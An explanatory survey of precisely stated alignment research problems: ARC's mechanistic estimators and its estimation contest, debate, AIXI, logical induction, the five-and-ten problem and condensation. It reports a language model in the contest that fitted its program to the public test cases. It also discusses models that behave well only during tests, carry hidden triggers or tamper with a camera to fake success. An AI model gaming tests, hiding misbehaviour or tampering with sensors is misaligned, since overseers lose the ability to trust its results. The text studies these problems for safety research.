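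ARC still lacks a formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator does not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a crude argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. With $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because the 100 results give no reason to change the estimate for the other inputs. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1.

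Without the third condition the principle is trivial, since sampling already satisfies the other two. But the third condition depends on an undefined word, so nobody can give the general principle to a prover. Researchers can still pose particular cases by fixing a type of network, proposing an algorithm, and asking for a proof that the algorithm is at least as efficient as sampling.

An explanation is also useful only if someone can find it. ARC has a version of the principle in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in no more time than the training takes. Tracking the training matters because of *obfuscation*, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were scrambled this way, nobody could extract an explanation from it, but someone who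 had tracked its training might have one.

The principle has not yet been shown to hold for realistic models. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests by ARC researchers on small language models with one to four layers, where the rare event was that the model's top choice for the next word was a particular unlikely word. The best methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling methods. ARC then went back to much simpler networks.

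### Estimating an average without sampling

The simplest case is a single neuron that applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$ to an input drawn from the standard normal distribution. Its average output has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)] = \int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

Sampling converges slowly. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.058. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples.

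A second layer makes this harder because its inputs are no longer normally distributed. Suppose two such neurons have independent inputs, and a third neuron applies ReLU to the difference of their outputs. That difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat it as normal, the formula gives an average output of $\sqrt{0.682}/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.329$, but the true value is 0.282. We can get a better estimate by also tracking how the distribution departs from normal.

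*Cumulants* measure this. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe features such as lopsidedness and heavy tails. In the example, the third cumulant is zero, and a standard correction using the fourth moves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. A normal approximation is more accurate in real networks than in this example because each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, which makes the total much closer to normal.

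Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turn this into an algorithm for *multilayer perceptrons*, or MLPs, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a function such as ReLU to every neuron. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, where every variance is 1 and everything else is 0, and then carries them through the network:

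- **At the weights**, each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old ones of the same order. For covariances, if $z = Wh$, then $\mathrm{Cov}[z_i, z_j] = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\mathrm{Cov}[h_a, h_b]$.
- **At the ReLU**, the algorithm approximates the function by a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, which gives formulas for the new cumulants in terms of the old ones. It keeps cumulants up to some order $K$ and drops the rest.

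After the last layer, the estimated mean is the answer.

The error analysis also led Wu and colleagues to change the algorithm. Two different neurons in a network of width $n$ typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 at width 256. The series for their new covariance contains successive powers of this number, so cutting it off early leaves little error. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network widens, so cutting off that series leaves a large error. Wu and colleagues handle the variance terms separately and, when $K$ is odd, also track one extra number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

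With the adjustments, the squared error falls as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width. The main theorem covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. If the target squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$, the best version of the algorithm takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ and sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of $n$.

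In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling when $K$ reached 4. The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, while sampling at such probabilities is worse than always guessing zero.

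Wu and colleagues leave open several questions that suit a prover. They expect the theorem to extend to general activation functions with more work. They conjecture that for $L$ hidden layers the error, measured relative to that of a single sample, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. They also do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones as the required error goes to zero. None of these questions needs a definition of "mechanistic" beyond the particular algorithm. But they all concern networks with random weights, not the trained networks that could cause a catastrophe.

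### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the estimation problem into a public contest with the company AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate its average outputs as accurately as possible within a fixed computing budget. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* encourages entrants to use language models. ARC wants to find out whether models can advance its core problems by repeatedly improving a score, but admits that it may not be able to learn general lessons from what the models write.

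Cumulant methods did well in the warm-up round, which used eight hidden layers. The organizers reported that the best entries seemed to combine ARC's third-order algorithm with small learned networks, and that many entrants appeared to have used language models. The organizers raised the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1, and the best methods then tended to be variations of sampling instead, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

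*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that ARC's third-order algorithm beat sampling by a factor of 46 at depth 4 but only 1.3 at depth 32, where the fourth-order version ran out of memory. Each layer adds a small error, which later layers carry forward without damping. The survey omits the leaders, who did not publish their methods and whose errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of the best published methods.

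Two of the published findings show that a method can score well without being what ARC wanted. One contestant improved the second-order cumulant method by multiplying its answer by 0.992. This cut the error roughly threefold and matched the third-order method with 1/500 of the compute. Nobody has derived the number from theory, so doing so is now a small open problem. Two other teams independently replaced random inputs with the same carefully chosen set of 66,048 directions. ARC's rule of thumb is that a method is probably mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, and these methods do. But they average over the inputs they tried and treat the rest as similar, which a mechanistic method must not do. Hilton had said that ARC could classify most algorithms confidently, with few borderline cases, but here the rule of thumb conflicts with the idea behind it.

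The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had anticipated some of this by offering a separate prize, awarded at its own discretion, for the best algorithmic idea. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimized by language models. Although a program can compute the contest score, a person still has to judge whether an entry is mechanistic.

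For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider (1,024 neurons) and shallower (16 layers) to give cumulant methods a better chance. This seems to have worked. In September, one contestant who tracked third-order cumulants and a simplified form of the fourth reported a squared error of about $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$, close to the public leaders' 1.7 to $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$, though the leaders used less computation. Submissions closed on October 17. The public scores are provisional because the final ranking depends on a rerun with networks that no entrant has seen.

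### Which parts of ARC's plan have precise statements

Estimating the output of random networks is one part of a larger plan. In June 2026, Michael Winer, an ARC researcher writing for himself rather than the organization, listed five ingredients of that plan, some much more precise than others.

| Ingredient | Is there a precise statement? |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Yes, for a particular type of network. The general principle depends on the undefined word "mechanistic". |
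| Finding structure as training adds it, and turning it into advice for the estimator | Not in general. Winer calls many of the ideas half-baked, and ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. |
| Handling real-world inputs | Partly. The questions become precise once someone specifies a family of possible input distributions. |
| Something to align to | No. ARC knows only that it needs a function that scores outputs or states of the world. |
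| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No. Nobody has stated a well-defined conjecture. |

The no-coincidence conjecture bears on the second ingredient only as a claim that structure exists, and gives no method for finding that structure in a network. Winer's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. For example, the game-playing system AlphaZero can be described very briefly by the rules of some games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the network from that description would take enormous computation, so useful advice might also need longer programs that run faster.

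Winer allows sampling for real-world inputs, since reasoning about a network can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework. He considers it safe to learn such facts from data because nature, unlike the model, has not been optimized to fool anyone. This becomes less safe as more of a model's inputs come from other models. In a simple case, where the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then apply a mechanistic estimator.

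*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows that the diamond is safe. The camera usually shows this because the diamond is there, but one day it might show it because the system has tampered with the camera. The idea is clear enough in English, but Winer cannot say how a detector would work and suspects that none of his colleagues can either. A prover cannot work on the problem until someone defines what counts as a different reason.

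Where the statements are precise, the work is easy to divide up. Winer suggests that academics could each take a type of function they know well and look for a good estimator. AI systems could presumably do the same, and AI should help most with this part of the work.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its full plan. He says his colleagues usually gave it a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate is much lower.

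He worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing in the weights explains why a man of that name became president. ARC would have to accept such facts as given. But then an explanation-finder might also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, and the plan would miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

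Matolcsi also doubts that an explanation-finder would look for the right explanations. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A system that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget trying to rediscover Newton's theory before it reached anything related to deception. Even a good estimator could miss a model that misbehaves only when shown the factors of a particular enormous number, because the probability of misbehavior on any inputs the developers can generate is practically zero.

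Jacob Hilton agreed that the plan is daunting and, after some discussion, that no realistic application can avoid the problem of unexplained facts. But he defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, and expected it to be useful for something even if the full plan failed. He also thought the problem of unexplained facts would be easier to state once such a framework existed.

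Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and has since returned to it, replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now distinguishes computation from data, and it expects to explain everything in a purely computational setting. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing its queen hurts one chess program against another, more accurately than by playing out games. The estimator can assume only facts about the outside world without explaining them. It should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack", over claims like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

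Christiano also thinks the new plan mostly avoids the problem of where to spend effort, because the explanation no longer targets particular behaviors. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, built up during training, which should help answer typical questions about the network. Unimportant details would go into the estimator's running time. He concedes that ARC must still choose which facts about the data to model.

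The reply makes ARC's position easier to test, since an estimator that could not handle chess programs would be clear evidence against it. The reply does less to address Matolcsi's worries about real data, which ARC has put off addressing. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 came mainly from ARC changing what it was trying to prove, and it is not obvious that a faster prover would have led ARC to that change.

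### Debate and universal agents

Debate theory borrows its definitions from complexity theory and already has precise theorems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018 and showed that a judge with limited time can get correct answers to far harder questions from two perfect debaters than from one adviser. With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, rather than only those in NP.

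Suppose, for example, a debater gives a false total for a list of about a million numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, so the opponent picks a half with a false total and asks again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can look up.

The opponent in this example can always tell which half is wrong. In harder cases, a dishonest debater may split a false claim into parts in such a way that finding the false part takes an infeasible amount of computation. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras devised a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. Their theorem assumes a kind of stability, roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the parts do not change the final answer much. A prover could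 look for a weaker assumption that is still sufficient, or for a counterexample when the assumption is dropped. No proof about the protocol can establish whether the questions people care about have this stability.

The theory of universal agents also starts from an exact definition. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. People can prove theorems about AIXI even though no computer can run it.

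Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities that add up to less than 1, because the programs behind them may stop making predictions. In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied how to interpret the missing probability. Suppose a hypothesis gives a 50% chance of a reward of 4 and a 30% chance of a reward of 10, and leaves 20% unassigned. If the missing 20% is the chance that the agent dies, and death is worth 0, the expected reward is 5. If it means the agent doesn't know what will happen, a cautious agent might assign that 20% to the lowest listed reward, 4, which gives an expected reward of 5.8. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the usual way of calculating AIXI's expected reward is a special case of the cautious rule, but that the death interpretation in its most general form is not. A prover can work out the consequences of either interpretation, but choosing between them requires deciding what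 the missing probability represents.

### What AI has contributed so far

There are few public accounts of an AI system proving, refuting or simplifying a named result in any of these programmes. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, but it is hard to connect that use to particular theorems. Wu and colleagues thank several people for ideas and comments in their acknowledgments, but no AI system. There is no tally like those for the Erdős problems, so outsiders cannot tell how often AI systems succeed on alignment questions or how much correction they need.

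The best-documented uses come from the estimation contest, where the result is a better algorithm or a measurement rather than a theorem. One contestant left almost all of the research to language models. A model first reimplemented ARC's third-order algorithm and then tried to improve it. When the score suddenly improved, the contestant had a second model check the work, and it found that the first had fitted the program to the public test cases. The contestant then banned that approach and moved to stricter tests.

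The project's most useful product may be a list of 69 ideas that failed, each with the measurement that ruled it out. The models also tested a shortcut used by other contestants, who had assumed without checking that a sampling method's error keeps falling in proportion to the number of samples, with no floor. Runs at four sample sizes supported this assumption for one contestant's method. The negative results need care, because a mistake in separating random from systematic error had reversed at least one verdict before the AI-written summary corrected it.

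This helps with work that researchers find tedious, and a program could score every attempt. It is weaker evidence about theorems, because a better score does not explain why a method works. ARC asks entrants to label unchecked explanations from language models as guesswork.

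## Alignment questions that still lack the right definition

ARC can state many of its questions precisely once it fixes a type of network. In agent foundations, finding a definition is often most of the work, and researchers can spend years on it before they have anything to prove. They have found a definition of good reasoning about unproved mathematics, but they still have no satisfactory definition of what it means for an agent to consider what would happen if it acted differently.

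### Logical induction

Probability theory works well for uncertainty about dice but badly for uncertainty about arithmetic. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2 (or from anything else), and a statement cannot be less probable than something that implies it. An ideal probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. A person who has not had time to compute the digit would sensibly assign it a probability of 10%, but the standard theory does not explain why that is sensible.

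For decades, researchers on this problem mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collects seventeen of them. For example, the reasoner's probabilities should be computable, they should become logically consistent in the long run, and claims given a probability of 30% should be true about 30% of the time. The list could not serve as a definition because some of the properties conflict. No computable method can both become consistent in the long run and grow certain of every statement of the form "for every $x$…" as it checks more cases.

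Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single criterion, which they explain through an imaginary stock market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between \$0 and \$1 for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow process publishes a few more theorems each day. The traders are computer programs that see all the prices so far and choose what to buy and sell. Each trader's computing time on day $n$ may grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

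To say when a trader has beaten the market, we value its holdings in every way that the theorems published so far still allow. Let $T_i$ be its trade on day $i$ and $D_n$ the set of theorems published by day $n$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ stand for any assignment of true and false that agrees with $D_n$. The trader *exploits* the prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ if the set of values

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\}$$

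has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, even after it is proved on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has put at most \$50 at risk by then. After that, every share is worth \$1, and the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, shares in A cost 20 cents, and shares in B cost 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and are worth at least \$10.

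The market also needs a condition to handle self-referential sentences, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price.

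This also gives a way to build a logical inductor. The algorithm combines the possible traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and picks prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that publishes theorems.

The criterion builds on an old argument about betting. Work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, published in the 1930s, defended the laws of probability by arguing that a bookmaker could drain money from anyone who broke them. But a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who misses a logical fact the bookmaker knows, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. In 1967 Ian Hacking called for a weaker condition. Garrabrant and colleagues got one by allowing only bookmakers with limited computing time.

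### What followed from the definition

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of the seventeen desired properties, that it be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others then followed as theorems. The proofs share a common pattern of supposing that the reasoner lacks the property and then describing a trader who would get rich by exploiting the reasoner.

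For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 cents on each swing.

A more surprising theorem is that logical inductors can predict that statements are true before they have been proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. We can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but this may take longer than anyone can wait. From some point on, a logical inductor will nevertheless give a probability close to 1 to the claim about the $n$th input by day $n$, however long the run would take. Otherwise a trader could buy a share in the latest claim whenever it cost less than 90 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect \$1 and start again.

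Other theorems show that a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" for large $n$, if the digits are hard to predict, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Once the logical induction criterion was defined, all of these were ordinary mathematical statements that a researcher could now give to an AI prover.

The definition does not cover everything people wanted, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, calls it a partial solution. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, many of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it gives no way to choose which questions are worth thinking about. Some details are matters of convenience. For example, the paper notes that the exact limit on the traders' computing time is not crucial.

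### How Garrabrant and colleagues found it

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins in 2013 with a proposal for assigning probabilities to sentences. Garrabrant and Abram Demski spent months trying to prove that the procedure converged, then abandoned it because it responded badly to certain new information.

In 2014 Garrabrant set a narrower goal, the *Benford test*. Some functions grow so fast that nobody can compute their values, but the first digits should follow a known pattern in which about 30% are 1s. An algorithm passes the test if it learns to give claims about these digits the right probability. In March 2015, after the group had failed repeatedly for about six months, Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, but it was "really hacky and ugly" and had no obvious tendency to settle on a probability for any single sentence. An earlier method of Demski's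 settled but didn't pass the test. Garrabrant spent most of the next year trying to get both properties in one algorithm.

Garrabrant found the answer on a walk to work in February 2016, when he realized that both properties were special cases of one requirement, that no gambler can beat the market. One type of gambler profits if the reasoner fails the Benford test, and another profits if its beliefs never become consistent. His colleague Jessica Taylor suggested the continuity condition, and they proved the central result that day. The group spent six more months tidying up the theory but hardly needed to change the algorithm, which already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

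The search for the definition thus took more than two years, and the central proof took a day. A modern prover would still have been useful. It might have settled the convergence question that Garrabrant and Demski worked on for months, and the Benford test was precise enough that an AI system could have looked for algorithms that pass it. It is less clear whether this would have led to the main idea sooner. Garrabrant already had an algorithm that passed the test. He kept going because it was ugly and because a good reasoner should also have a second property, not because a proof had failed. Faster answers could also have shortened the time he spent on the two properties, and he might not have seen what they had in common without working on both for so long.

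### The five-and-ten problem

One of the seventeen wishes is that a reasoner should give sensible answers about impossible situations, and it is doubtful that logical inductors satisfy it. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, the logically correct answer is that every statement follows from its being false, including 1 = 2, because a contradiction implies anything. The 1993 answer seems better, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that logical inductors would give answers like it.

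An agent that can reason about its own program faces the same difficulty with its choices. If it can work out that it will take action A, then "I take action B" is as impossible as a counterexample to Fermat's theorem. But to choose well, it has to compare A with B. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill.

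The agent in their example has access to its own program and to the program of its tiny universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. For a long but limited time, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with $x > y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

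This looks safe, since the sensible values are $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, but given enough time to search, the agent takes the \$5. The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". The theorem is that if a formal system can prove $\Box P \to P$ ("if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true"), then it can prove $P$ itself. So even if everything a system proves is true, it can prove $\Box P \to P$ only for sentences it can already prove.

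The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that refers to itself and says "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$":

$$\Psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\Psi \to P).$$

Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. Then $\Box\Psi \to P$ is provable, since $\Psi$ is equivalent to it, and so is $\Box\Psi$, because the system can check its own proofs. Therefore $P$ is provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove $\Box\Psi \to \Box P$. If it can also prove $\Box P \to P$, it can prove $\Box\Psi \to P$, which is equivalent to $\Psi$. It can then prove $\Box\Psi$, and therefore $P$.

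In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent has time to find. The agent finds a proof with $x > y$, so it takes the \$5.
2. The universe pays \$5. The first half of $P$ is therefore true.
3. The agent does not take the \$10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true too.
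4. Both halves hold. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this itself, because steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs and the rules of logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the \$10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the \$10. More thinking time or a better theorem prover makes an agent of this design do worse, because it takes the \$10 by default if it runs out of time before finding the proof.

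An AI prover could confirm each of the six steps. That would establish that the meaning of "if I take the 10, I get 0" in standard logic is not what a sensible chooser means by the consequences of taking the \$10. Researchers would still not know the right meaning.

### Attempts to repair it

The same failure can occur without a rule that takes the \$5 whenever the agent finds a proof and the \$10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer agent that looks for any proof about both payoffs, shortest first, and then takes the better option. This agent gets the simple problem right because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But if we rewrite the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the true payoffs become harder to prove while the spurious proof stays about as short, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

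Probabilities don't solve the problem either. The usual way to evaluate an action $A$ is to find the probability of each outcome $B$ given that action:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)}.$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0. Adding a little uncertainty makes the fraction meaningful, but the answer can still be bad. Suppose that an agent nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Turning right then looks terrible, because the agent's circuits are damaged in every case where it turns right. If the agent always turns left for that reason, something is wrong with how it makes decisions.

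A more promising remedy is for the agent to try every action occasionally, at random moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but a random action can have different consequences from the same action done as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The interviewer may miss or forgive one unpredictable theft, so the applicant could learn that stealing pays, even though an applicant who steals as a policy won't get the job.

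Others have tried changing the logic or the question the agent asks. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Blocking Löb's theorem removes one source of spurious proofs, but the agent still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took the \$10. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, in which the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that they do not explain how to calculate this when the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He also questions why the agent should suppose one, since it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who picks the other option. Such agents are possible,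 so that supposition involves no contradiction.

A prover could work out what an agent would do under either supposition, if someone wrote both down exactly. It could also find counterexamples, which often defeat proposals in this area. The online post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* offers a repair based on the idea that a choice cannot be good merely because of what we infer from having made it. *A rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*, a follow-up by the same writer, describes a game in which the repaired agent refuses to cooperate, and concludes that the repair needs an extra assumption.

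Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there is no right definition to find. The correct choice looks obvious to us because we stand outside the problem. We can swap one agent for another and compare results because we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world has to make that division for itself, and Demski and Garrabrant think that this is most of the problem. Still, people easily choose \$10 over \$5. Someone who is sure of taking the \$10 might make an absurd prediction about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", and still choose correctly. So human decision-making involves something that the formal models lack.

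Demski and Garrabrant study the choice between a \$5 and a \$10 bill because even in so simple a case, where the agent knows everything about the world, nobody can say exactly what the consequences of an action are. They are not worried that future AI systems will take the wrong bill. It is easy to write a program that takes the \$10, but they want a general account of consequences that also gives sensible answers in cases where nobody knows the answer in advance. They have no test for such an account as precise as the one for logical induction, which a reasoner fails if an efficient trader can get rich by betting against its beliefs.

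### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is an attempt to define "concept". It has exact definitions and a substantial theorem, but its supporters do not think it is finished. Demski explains it in a 2025 review, *Condensation*. Ordinary information theory is about making a record as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack all of the shortest record before using any of it. Eisenstat looks instead for the record that makes questions easiest to answer.

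Demski pictures an information desk with a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The only thing to minimize is the total amount of text fetched.

Suppose that visitors ask about fluid mechanics, which needs 30 pages of its own, and population dynamics, which needs 25, and that both depend on the same 20 pages about differential equations. We could arrange the material in three ways:

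| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 75 pages | 75 pages | 75 pages |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Three notebooks, one of them for the equations | 50 | 45 | 75 |

The third arrangement is never worse than the others, whatever visitors ask, and it puts differential equations in a separate notebook. The theory explains concepts in roughly the same way, as information that a good filing system would store separately because several questions depend on it.

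In the mathematical version, the questions and the notebooks become random variables, and *entropy* replaces page counts. Entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to record something. The clerk must always fetch at least the entropy of all the answers taken together, and a condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must nearly match, notebook for notebook. If this applied to real minds, an AI system and a person who both organized their knowledge well would have concepts that translate into each other. Researchers might then be able to read a neural network's concepts from its internal activity.

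One of Demski's several reasons for caution is that a perfect condensation may not exist, even approximately. For example, someone could toss two fair coins and ask whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these answers are independent, so they share no information, and each question needs its own one-bit notebook. A visitor who asks all three questions gets three bits, although two would be enough, since the first two answers determine the third.

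The theory also ignores how much computation is needed. The score stays the same even if the clerk needs a million years to work out an answer from the notebooks. The rules of the desk also seem artificial to Demski, although the results depend on them. Demski tried relaxing them, so that several questions count as one complicated question and a master notebook tells the clerk what else to fetch. The best filing system then stores a separate compressed answer to every possible question, and shared concepts disappear. Penalizing the use of shelf space as well might bring them back, but nobody has worked out that theory.

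AI provers suit this kind of work because the definitions are exact, so a researcher can change a rule and see what follows. A prover should also catch slips like the one a reader pointed out in a comment on Demski's review. The paper's definition requires equivalent systems to have the same number of variables, so adding a variable that never changes produces a system that is not equivalent to the original, even though it contains no new information.

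The harder test is whether the theory picks out the right concepts. Demski recommends working through many examples to see whether the best notebooks are the ones a thoughtful person would consider meaningful. A machine can find the best notebooks, but a person has to judge them. In the 2026 follow-up, *condensation and relevance*, Demski tries to say more about what the theory gets right, which is that answering a typical question requires only a small part of the information. Gillen lists understanding concepts, building on condensation, among the current projects of the Resolution team, which includes Demski and Eisenstat.

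### How common the problem is

Alex Altair thinks agent foundations as a whole is in this position. In *Agent foundations*, Altair calls the field neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians may study any definition they like, but agent foundations researchers are trying to describe something real. Scientists observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas Altair thinks we already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what kinds of agents they will produce. On this view researchers lack understanding rather than data, and Altair has never felt the need to run an experiment.

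A long reply to the post disputes this. It argues that humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and that today's AI models are easy to test, so if a theory of agents implies nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about future systems. The critic most wants to know how much, if at all, real minds behave like the theory's agents, and observation could help answer that. Another reader defends armchair work, citing Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic answers that such ideas in physics succeeded because people later tested them.

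The critic is right that a definition needs some test besides elegance, but the test doesn't have to be an experiment. Garrabrant and colleagues could check their criterion against a list of things a good reasoner should do, much of it from earlier work by philosophers and statisticians. A list like that is much harder to write for counterfactuals. The commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* who called many alignment problems ill-defined or intractable gives counterfactuals as an example. The situations they describe cannot exist, so it takes philosophical progress just to say what properties a good account of them should have.

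The same commenter explains why even well-defined problems may be out of reach. Programs vary so much that it is hard to prove anything about them in general, and fields such as computability theory advance mainly where their objects have extra structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, so the task is to find versions of its problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI. Another commenter, a mathematician who sometimes thinks about these questions, agrees.

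Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, is more pessimistic in the same thread. He sees alignment as more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one, and doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter. In his experience, few people are willing to spend years with an unresolved question while keeping their basic ideas open to revision. By contrast, Levine offers mathematicians a public collection of problems that grew out of his survey. While he was writing the survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas. Open problems are evidently easy to produce now, and the disagreement is about how much solving them would matter.

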